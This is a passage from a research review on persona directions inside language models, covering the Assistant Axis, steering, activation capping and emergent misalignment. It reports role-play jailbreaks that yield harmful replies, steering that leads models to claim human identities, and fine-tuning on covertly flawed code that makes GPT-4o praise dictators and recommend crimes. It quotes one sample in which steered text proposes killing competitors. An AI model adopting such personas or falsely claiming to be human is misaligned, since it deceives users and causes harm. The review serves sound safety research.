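Another possibility is that the axis tracks style. When Yoo and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the role-playing end of the axis, a Chinese word for "eternal" was among the ten strongest matches in 27 of the 31 languages, and words for "forever" and "ancient" also appeared. Ghosts and bards tend to talk like this, but an assistant that writes an elegy at a user's request will use the same vocabulary, and that alone may move its reading toward the role-playing end.

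Plain, casual writing might also lower the reading. The evidence comes from research on simulated users, which are language models told to play a customer or a student so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, and researchers suspect the assistant persona still influences them. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the user's side of a conversation, mainly in Qwen 3.5 9B.

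Jeong and colleagues took 720 real dialogues, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming and creative writing. The model wrote reflections on each dialogue from the user's point of view and from the assistant's. They recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection and subtracted the assistant's from the user's, which should cancel out the topic because both kinds of reflection concern the same conversation. They call the average difference the user role vector.

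They compared this vector with directions for 20 traits associated with assistants. Most of the traits pointed away from the user, with negative cosines, and accommodating, rational and cooperative did so most strongly. The cosines were modest, though, and a few traits, including patient and deferential, pointed slightly towards the user.

Much of what the vector tracks seems to be writing style. In 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations, the simulated students' projections onto the vector correlated at 0.52 with how closely their writing style matched that of real students. The correlation with how they interacted, such as how often they asked for guidance, was only 0.20. When Jeong and colleagues added the vector to the model's activations, the model wrote shorter and more casual messages.

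A model may therefore move away from assistant-like traits just by writing briefly and informally. Whether this also lowers its reading on the Assistant Axis is unknown, since Jeong and colleagues compared their vector only with trait directions. Researchers could find out by extracting both directions from one model and measuring the angle between them. If they overlap, a terse reply in slang would look like a small departure from the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin's readings during user messages already hint that the axis picks up the user's side of a conversation.

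In 100 longer simulations, the projection onto the user role vector fell as the conversation went on, so the simulated users became less like users. This may reflect a pull back towards the default assistant, but a falling projection on one direction doesn't show where the activations moved.

### Why the map fits both clusters and a continuum

Principal component analysis uses only the variances of the points and the correlations between their coordinates, and very different arrangements of points can share these. A map with few dimensions and the assistant at one end is therefore not enough to show that the personas are separate characters.

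In the example of four roles, two lie at 2 on the east–west line and two at −2, so their variance along that line is 4. Seven roles spaced evenly from −3 to 3 would also have a variance of 4. If their north–south positions still had a variance of 1 and were unrelated to their east–west positions, the first component would again run east–west and hold 80% of the total variance. An assistant at the eastern end would be at the edge in both cases, but it would belong to a separate cluster in the first and to a continuous range of roles in the second.

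Beckmann and Butlin favour the idea of separate persona regions, but they accept that low dimensionality does not show that such regions exist. The roles near the default assistant, such as the generalist and the interpreter, do not settle the question either. Their closeness might mean that characters shade into one another. However, models often take on roles like these while still describing themselves as an AI, so the nearby points may be the same assistant doing different jobs and belong to one cluster.

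Lu and colleagues used the map to find its main directions and did not test it for clusters. Such a test should start from individual answers, because a role vector is an average of answers and can fall in a gap between them. The answers that the judge marked as "somewhat" role-playing would be especially useful, since they should fill the space between the assistant's answers and the fully role-playing ones if character varies smoothly. The data already exists, since the two maps drew on about 912,000 answers from each model.

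A density analysis would look for sparse regions between crowded ones. A clustering analysis would fit one broad group to some of the answers, then two groups, then more, and check which version best predicts the remaining answers. Researchers should run both on more than the first two or three components, which capture the largest differences, because a small difference could separate two tight clusters.

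The results would still depend on the roles, prompts and languages the researchers chose. Claude Sonnet 4's list includes a ghost, a wraith and several other eerie beings, so a dense region in that part of the map might only reflect how many such roles are on the list. An even spread of prompts would help, as would including replies from ordinary conversations in which nobody assigned a role. Mixing languages would create a different problem, because answers in Swahili and English could form two clusters even if the assistant had the same character in both.

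Clear gaps that survived these checks would be good evidence that some combinations of traits are rare, but they would not show that the crowded regions are basins. Testing that requires pushing a model out of a crowded region and seeing whether it returns.

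## What changes when activations are pushed along these directions

A projection can correlate with a trait without helping to cause it. For example, when a model claims to be a ghost, its low projection on the Assistant Axis might only reflect its old-fashioned vocabulary. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations along it while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see whether the replies change.

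*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five personality traits that worked well for probing but less well for steering.

### How hard to push

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the basic formula, in which each activation *h* gains a multiple of the direction *v*:

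*h* ← *h* + α*v*

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes activations in the opposite direction. Researchers usually make the change at one layer, and later layers then take the altered residual stream as input.

Layers rescale the stream before they read it, so a push matters less when the activation is already long. Activation lengths vary a good deal even within a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. A push of length 30 would be 40% of the first and only 16% of the second. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled their pushes to *L*, the average activation length at the chosen layer, which they measured on real chatbot conversations:

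*h* ← *h* + α*L* (*v* / |*v*|)

If *L* is 5 and *v* points east, a strength of 0.5 moves the activation (4, 3) to (6.5, 3).

Any large enough push will disturb a network, so a good experiment also tests random directions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with ten random vectors in a Gemma and a Qwen model. In Gemma, directions for critical roles reduced sycophancy more than the random vectors did once the strength reached 1,000, and the gap was widest at 2,000. In Qwen, some replies had already degraded at 500. These strengths are not scaled to activation length, so the same number can be a mild push in one model and a destructive one in another.

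A direction that works on average can still fail on particular prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual difference-of-means method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that it moved behaviour the wrong way on many inputs.

### Traits the default leaves out

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits, covering general style, the manner of a clinician or primary-school teacher, and the habits of an AI agent carrying out tasks. They multiplied each persona vector by strengths from 0 to 2.5. At a strength of 1, the shift is as large as the difference between the average activations for replies with and without the trait.

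A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if it averaged at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits and 24 natural ones, and gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable and 29 natural. Steering had little effect on the few others.

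The natural traits are roughly those a developer would want in an assistant. All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, as were six of the 17 clinician traits, including empathy and humility about what one knows. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six that were natural.

Steering had its largest effects on traits that the default persona excludes. In Qwen3-8B, scores rose by 42 points for hyperbole, 41 for impoliteness and 39 for hallucination, averaged over the layers tested. In gpt-oss-20b, they rose by 46 for hyperbole and 33 for sycophancy. Steering Qwen3-8B to be more respectful or dependable changed those scores by less than two points.

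Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain only ten points, however strongly the direction affects it. A fairer test would use negative strengths to check whether patience and empathy fall as readily as hyperbole rises, but Zeng and colleagues did not test these systematically. Their results show that the default persona can take on other traits, but give little evidence about how hard it is to remove the traits it already has.

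Some traits may also have peaked below the highest steering strength tested. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a trait typically peaks at a low or moderate strength and then fades, while coherence and relevance fall as strength increases. Zeng and colleagues computed each gain by comparing only strengths 0 and 2.5, so a trait that peaked in between could appear hard to steer. That might be why gpt-oss-20b's humour score fell by 27 points when they steered it towards humour. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) criticises summaries of this kind in general and argues for measuring the effect across the whole range of strengths.

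### Pushing towards two traits at once

If traits could be adjusted independently, a model should be able to show any two of them together. Zeng and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with the highest score it had reached alone.

A pair counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

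| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

In a third of the pairs of steerable traits, the two traits destroyed each other, but this happened in none of the 51 pairs that included a default trait. Zeng and colleagues describe the default traits as anchors. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only three of the 19 traits were defaults in this model, and each of those pairs includes at least one of the three.

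It isn't clear why two traits should suppress each other. Some of the destructive pairs, such as evil and sarcastic, seem compatible. The vectors in destructive pairs don't cancel either, since their average cosine similarity was 0.24, slightly higher than the 0.13 for constructive pairs.

A likelier cause is that the combined push was too strong. Two pushes of equal length at right angles combine into one 1.4 times as long, and each of these was already at maximum strength. This explanation would also fit Feng and colleagues' finding that the effects of two vectors add up, since the changes in their example were all under ten points. Repeating the 171 pairs at half strength would test this.

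The collapses are evidence against the idea that traits vary fully independently, at least at high strength. They don't obviously support separate basins either. A model that had moved from one basin to another should show a recognisable character, but the scores for these pairs show only that two particular traits had faded. The replies could be nonsense, or they could express a third character that nobody scored.

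### Away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues used steering to test whether the Assistant Axis controls how readily a model gives up its identity as an AI. They chose 50 roles near the assistant's end of the axis, such as researcher and debugger. The models would normally take on these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Each role had four system prompts and five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?", for 1,000 combinations in all. They added the axis direction to the activations at a middle layer, at every token, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge who seemed to be speaking.

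All three models took on new identities more often when steered away from the assistant, but the identities differed.

- Llama 3.3 70B was the most likely to leave the assistant behind, and its new characters were evenly split between human and nonhuman ones.
- Gemma 2 27B seldom claimed to be human. It preferred software-like or otherwise nonhuman identities.
- Qwen 3 32B was the most likely to claim to be human, often with a birthplace and years of experience.

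When asked its name in the role of a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen. Pushing its activations away from the assistant made it answer as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. A harder push made it answer as "C-17", who prays to "the god of the code". Strong steering also made Llama's and Gemma's answers mystical and theatrical. For example, Gemma said it was the gavel when given the role of a judge.

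So the assistant has no single opposite. This makes sense because the far end of Lu and colleagues' axis is an average over hundreds of roles, and no character has to exist at that average. Pushing activations toward that end lowers their projection onto the axis, but the prompt and the model's other tendencies determine which character replaces the assistant.

A modest change of direction can alter the result. Lu and colleagues also steered Qwen along the first principal component of the role map, which is related but not identical to the axis. Qwen then invented human lives more often and sounded mystical less often than when steered along the axis. The mystical voice may therefore come partly from the list of roles, which includes ghosts and wraiths. Researchers could measure how much by steering along an axis built only from human occupations.

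The theatrical style may also come from fiction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, to look for features that are nearly inactive when a model answers as the assistant. The features it found were most active in stories and somewhat active in role-play. Steering with them moved the model between the assistant and role-playing, both in its text and along an axis much like Lu and colleagues'. If the network uses some of the same machinery for role-play and storytelling, a strong push away from the assistant could easily make the model theatrical.

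The axis affects safety as well as identity. Some attacks ask a model to play a character who would go along with harmful requests. On a sample of 1,100 such prompts, Lu and colleagues got harmful replies between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Without the assigned character, the same kinds of question produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant considerably reduced the rate of harmful replies to the attacks. Often the model answered a harmless version of the question instead of refusing.

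### Activation capping

Steering has a drawback as a safety measure, which is that it pushes every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving well. Lu and colleagues designed activation capping to intervene only when the projection onto the Assistant Axis is too low. Despite the name, it sets a minimum:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is the minimum allowed projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the bracket contains the smaller of −2 and 0, which is −2. Subtracting −2*v* adds two units along the axis and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. In both cases, the part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

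Lu and colleagues developed the method on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. To set τ, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from the replies collected for their maps. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the default assistant's average projection, so the method must nudge many ordinary replies too.

Capping one layer was not enough. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Later layers may undo a change made at a single layer. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that the layers correct activations back into basins, which would have this effect. A more ordinary explanation is that the role prompt is still part of the conversation, and attention can bring its influence back into the residual stream at any later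 layer.

With these settings, harmful replies to the role-based attacks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings improved a few of the scores slightly.

This is a strong result for a change to one number per layer, and it makes it hard to argue that the axis merely tracks vocabulary. But many attacks still succeed. A 60% cut from a starting rate between 65% and 89% leaves a rate between about 26% and 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same tests they report results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, where holding a model close to its assistant persona seems most likely to do damage.

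In one conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted a role that called for unethical advice, but it either refused the requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The model can evidently adopt a role without adopting the values that came with it.

In both models, capping along the first principal component reduced harmful replies less than capping along the axis did. Some of the protection must therefore come from the part of the axis that separates the default assistant from role-players in general, rather than the part that separates one role from another.

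If the assistant were a basin, the model would return to it without intervention. Capping instead keeps activations from passing a limit the researchers chose. It would work just as well if the assistant were a position along a continuous trait with nothing pulling the model back, so these results don't require a basin.

### What a sudden change can and can't show

If personas are separate basins, a gentle push should change behaviour very little, and a slightly harder one should tip the model into another basin. A response curve, which plots behaviour against steering strength, would therefore be flat, then steep, then flat again. Many real curves have this shape, but separate basins are not the only possible cause.

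In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements associated with personas such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model could answer only yes or no. The researchers changed its answers by steering its activations towards the persona and by putting up to 128 examples of persona-like answers in the prompt.

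Their theory treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, the persona and everything else. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the alternative. With the symbols slightly changed, it says:

log-odds of the persona's answer = *b* + *am* + *cN*^*k*

Here *b* is the starting point, *m* is the steering strength and *N* is the number of examples. The constants *a* and *c* set how much steering and examples count. Because *k* is less than 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The log-odds change linearly with steering strength, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve because it can't go below 0 or above 1.

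Take *b* = −4 and *a* = 2, with no examples in the prompt:

| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

Every step adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the first step raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second by 38. Anyone who saw only the last column might think the model had crossed a boundary at a strength of 2.

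Examples and steering can also substitute for each other. If *c* is 1 and *k* is one half, the unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. At a steering strength of 1, it needs four. A small amount of steering can thus make a model reach 50% after far fewer examples, which is a safety concern whatever the cause.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities, and the results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula stops fitting at large strengths, where the answers drift towards an even split between yes and no.

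Nothing in this theory holds a model on one side or the other, so if the push is reduced, the probability goes back down the same curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues make this point even clearer, though that wasn't their aim. They analysed a simplified model that turns each activation directly into scores for the next token. It has no later layers that could pull a steered activation back, so it can't have basins of this kind, but the probability of the target concept still follows an S-shaped curve.

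Bigelow and colleagues show that a steep curve is poor evidence for a basin. Their result doesn't rule basins out, because they assumed two alternatives from the start, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can't describe a character in between.

The way researchers score behaviour can make a gradual change look like a jump. A judge who must label a speaker as human or AI has to switch labels at some point, even if the replies change gradually. *CBMAS* (2026) reports a possible tipping point near zero steering strength, where supportive words start to rank above competing words as the model's next token. But the gap between the two sets of scores rises continuously with strength, and the ranking flips when the gap passes zero.

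A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. If each prompt flips abruptly from one character to another but at a different steering strength, the average across prompts will still climb gradually, as it would for a continuous trait. Something like this may have happened when Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b with the evil vector from its fine-tuned variant. At the most effective setting, the replies averaged 62 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 44. As with the variant's own replies, a spread that wide means most were either very evil or hardly evil at all.

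In some of the harmless replies, the model's written reasoning had started towards harmful content and then turned back. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this was the pull of a basin or a habit from training. A habit is plausible because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to consult safety policies in its reasoning before it answers.

Stopping the push halfway through a reply would be more informative. A model pushed into a separate basin should stay there by itself, whereas a shift along a continuous trait would last only if something else sustained it. The text already written could confuse the result, though. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found a single neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model's output from English to Chinese when pushed. If the push ended halfway through a reply, the model might continue in Chinese just because the reply so far was in Chinese, without any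 lasting change in its internal state. A persona could outlast a push for the same reason, so a test for basins also has to remove the words the model wrote while it was being steered.

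## How pre-training forms the directions and post-training adjusts them

Most of the directions described so far were found in post-trained chat models. Post-training might have created them, for example as a by-product of teaching a model to avoid cruelty. Or they might already exist in the base model, which was trained to predict a great deal of text by and about cruel people. The persona selection model predicts that they already exist in the base model. Even if a model inherits all its directions from pre-training, it could still acquire a separate assistant basin during post-training.

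### Trait vectors during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4.2 billion training tokens and the full 6.1 trillion, most of them early in training. They tried to extract vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each snapshot by having the model continue sentences about the character Alex, as in their comparison of evil vectors.

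They tested each vector by adding it to the activations of the snapshot it came from. To keep the snapshots comparable, they scaled the added vector to half the average activation length for three traits and 30% for humour. They measured a vector's effect as the number of points it added to the judge's score out of 100 for the trait.

The first two snapshots produced no vectors because the text they generated was incoherent or didn't show the trait. At 12.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.22% of the way through pre-training, vectors for three of the four traits worked, raising scores by 10 points for evil, 12 for sycophancy and 17 for impoliteness. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

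For example, when the snapshot at 21 billion tokens was given a sentence to continue about Alex's business competitors, it normally wrote that Alex would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

The traits developed at different rates. Evil was close to its full strength by 29 billion tokens, while impoliteness grew from 17 points to 38 by the end of pre-training. A humour vector first appeared at 21 billion tokens, and no humour vector added more than 9 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier if they are common and simple in the training text. But the measurements are noisy, so small differences between snapshots mean little. For example, the sycophancy vector added 42 points at 415 billion tokens but only 16 at the end.

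The method also can't find the direction for a trait that the model can't yet express in its writing. A snapshot might distinguish jokes from plain statements long before it can write a joke, so the humour direction may appear late only because jokes are hard to write. The directions could therefore form earlier than these dates suggest.

### How much of an early direction survives

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pre-training. This is far above chance, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The content also changed. For example, sadism became more common in the evil text early in training.

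Even so, Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the direction persists and that post-training "only tunes its volume". They tested this by adding vectors from the base model's snapshots to the finished assistant's activations. The table compares the results with those for vectors extracted from the assistant itself.

| Trait | Points added by the earliest vector | By the vector from the end of pre-training | By the assistant's own vector |
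|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.1 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 4.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 0.8 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Humour | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The middle column supports their conclusion for every trait except humour, but the first column mostly doesn't. The earliest evil vector had a statistically significant effect on the finished assistant, but it was only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, too small for a user to notice. The impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pre-training. Sycophancy was the only trait whose earliest vector had a usefully large effect.

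The assistant's own vectors were also much stronger than those from the base model, so post-training may have changed the directions themselves as well as how strongly the model activates them. Part of the difference in strength could come from the format, since the base model's vectors come from text about Alex, while the assistant was answering in a chat.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B and could already extract vectors from its earliest public snapshot, taken after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pre-training. In the finished Apertus assistant, vectors from the end of pre-training raised sycophancy by 30 points and impoliteness by 29, far more than in OLMo. But no evil vector from any stage of pre-training added as much as 10 points. How well a pre-training direction works in the finished assistant evidently depends on both the trait and the model.

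### What each stage of post-training changes

OLMo's developers also released the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program checks and finds correct. The next table shows how many points each version's own vector added.

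| Trait | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humour | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

The effects for evil and sycophancy peak after fine-tuning, then have their largest falls during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that post-training suppresses harmful traits mainly at the DPO stage, but for evil, DPO returns the effect roughly to its level in the base model. The peak may be an artefact, because a model that follows instructions will act out a trait more clearly and so give a cleaner vector. Impoliteness instead falls sharply after fine-tuning on polite conversations, then partly recovers.

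These figures measure how far a push can move the model, so they don't show that DPO makes the assistant less evil in ordinary use, although it may well do so. A model that is never evil by default could still have a high score.

### The Assistant Axis in base models

Lu and colleagues checked whether the main directions along which roles differ in the chat version of Gemma 2 27B also appear in the base version. They ran the chat model's role-playing answers through the base model, recorded the activations and repeated the principal component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99, though this may partly reflect what all the role vectors have in common.

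The result shows that the base model distinguishes a bard from an engineer in much the same way as the chat model does. Because the base model only read these answers, the result does not show that it would produce either character unprompted.

The default assistant's answers were again at one end of the first component, even though the base model had never received training as the assistant. At least part of the assistant's extreme position must therefore come from the kind of text it writes rather than from who the model "is".

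Steering gives more direct evidence about what the axis does before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. They then sampled 400 completions of each opening, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", at each steering strength.

When pushed towards the assistant, both models more often described supportive professional work, such as therapy or consulting, and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose much less often. They also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Gemma described itself as less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama described itself as less creative and less curious.

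The axis therefore has a meaning even in models that have no assistant. It separates helpful professionals from mystics, which fits the role map, where consultants and ghosts are at opposite ends. Lu and colleagues infer that the chat model's axis comes mainly from these human characters and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

### What post-training adds

Other research also finds that post-training builds on the base model. *Represented but misread* summarises earlier comparisons in which most representations carried over and fine-tuning tended to strengthen existing mechanisms. The persona selection model's full claim is harder to defend, because post-training seems to affect the assistant differently from every other character.

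*Represented but misread* (2026) mainly argues that post-training changes how a model reads out information it already represents. This would leave a direction in place but change its effect on behaviour. Three other studies point to changes tied specifically to the assistant.

In the coin-flip test from the background section, a post-trained Claude model expected a user's coin to land on the side that led to a harmless task. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found the same bias in open-weight models. Base models stayed near even odds, while the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless side a probability of about 83% and that of Llama 3.1 8B about 54%. Developers normally train only on the assistant's replies, so this bias wouldn't be expected if the assistant's character affected only its own turns.

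In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared at the DPO stage. A related reasoning model, OLMo 3 32B Think, also went through DPO but did not develop the bias. The Think model's preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's compared chat replies, so the content of the data probably matters more than the method. Nguyen offers two explanations, and the results fit both. The assistant character may affect how the network represents the user, or post-training may have given the network itself a preference that no longer belongs to any one character.

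The second study, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), measured how certain models are about the next token. Llama 3.1 70B read replies that it and four other models had written. The chat version was more certain when reading its own replies, especially in the assistant's turn, while the base version showed almost no such difference. The chat version was most certain when it had both written and read the text as the default assistant, rather than as a prompted character such as a pirate. G. and Lindsey take this as a sign that the model stops merely simulating the assistant and starts to act as it. They also consider the simpler explanation that the model is more familiar with the assistant, because post-training contains far more assistant text than pirate text.

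The third, *Many Are My Names*, compared the features active in Gemma 3 4B when it answered as the assistant, played a role or wrote a story. Role-play shared many features with the assistant (44 at the middle layer studied), while stories shared only seven. A dog that the model plays in a chat therefore keeps more of the assistant's features than a dog in a story does, though the two should be alike if the assistant were just one more character. The study covered only post-trained models, so it can't show when this difference arose.

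Post-training seems to select a character from material formed in pre-training, but it also gives that character a special status. The trait vectors and the role map might not show this status, because both describe how characters differ in content.

### Training the assistant in from the start

If post-training selects from characters in the pre-training text, changing that text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

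Minder and colleagues went further and added comments from the assistant to the pre-training text. They used a language model to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents. Half of these documents were harmful and half benign, by volume. Each comment responded to its document in line with a written set of values, and a special marker identified the assistant as the speaker.

These comments appeared throughout pre-training for some models and only near the end for others. All the models received the same post-training. This makes for a good comparison because the models learned the same amount about the persona, but at different times.

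The timing of exposure affected the models' values. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the early version of a 3-billion-parameter model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version. The gap was about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on less text. The larger early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. However, late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks.

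The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training conversations also expressed the persona's values in its own voice, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. In one test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while a model without the comments never cited it. Post-training had evidently connected the assistant to something the network learned earlier.

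The experiment by Minder and colleagues shows that text seen early in training can shape an assistant in ways that a modest amount of post-training doesn't reproduce. Their conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining" is too strong, because their models are small and their post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning. The preference for harmless tasks that Nguyen reports was near zero in the base models and appeared at a later stage, which Minder's models never went through.

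### Shared dimensions and separate regions

The directions inherited from pre-training show that the assistant and other characters vary along many of the same dimensions, but not whether the characters fall into separate basins or spread out continuously. Post-training could create a basin without adding a new dimension.

If post-training created a new basin, one might expect the finished assistant to resist a push more than the base model does. OLMo's results show no general increase in resistance. A push of similar relative strength added slightly more evil and sycophancy to the finished assistant than to the base model, and only impoliteness became much harder to induce. This is weak evidence against a new basin, because a push half the length of the activation might move a model out of any basin, and because the two models were writing in different formats.

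The persistence of values in Minder and colleagues' models seems to be weak evidence for a basin. After further training on chemistry material, the early versions kept their lead on values, but their scores fell. The models kept most of their original behaviour only when the researchers mixed in some of the earlier safety data. Further training also changes the network itself, so it would reshape any basins rather than test whether the model returns to one after a small disturbance.

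A better test would be to run the interrupted-push test from the previous section on each of OLMo's public snapshots. If only the later snapshots return to the assistant persona, post-training has made a basin. If the base model also returns to whatever character it was writing before, the return comes from a more general tendency to continue in the same voice.

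## How narrow fine-tuning shifts a model toward a harmful persona

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised dataset, and it can change the model's behaviour well beyond what the dataset covers. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

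Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asks for the flawed code as teaching material for a security course. The code was nearly identical, but a model fine-tuned on this version mostly stayed well behaved, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. According to the persona selection model, training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the answers it is trained on. Someone who supplies a flawed example on request may be a teacher, but someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious.

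How often the models misbehave depends heavily on the questions they are asked. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above about 50 for coherence.

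If personas are separate basins, fine-tuning may have moved the model from the Assistant's basin into a malicious one, but if personas are continuous, it may only have shifted some traits.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what harmful fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations for pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 questions through the model before and after the fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. Finally, they steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

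The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Across the datasets examined, the rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

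When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. We would expect this from a graded shift scored by a judge with a strict threshold, but a model approaching the edge of its basin might look the same.

Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic characters in fiction. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate some of these, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors.

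### Similar directions from different bad advice

Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested whether different harmful datasets change a model in the same way. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice, then computed the difference in mean activations between each copy's misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's account, the resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

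Removing one model's misalignment direction from its activations at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. This is good evidence that the models share something that affects their behaviour. Soligo and colleagues caution that one effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

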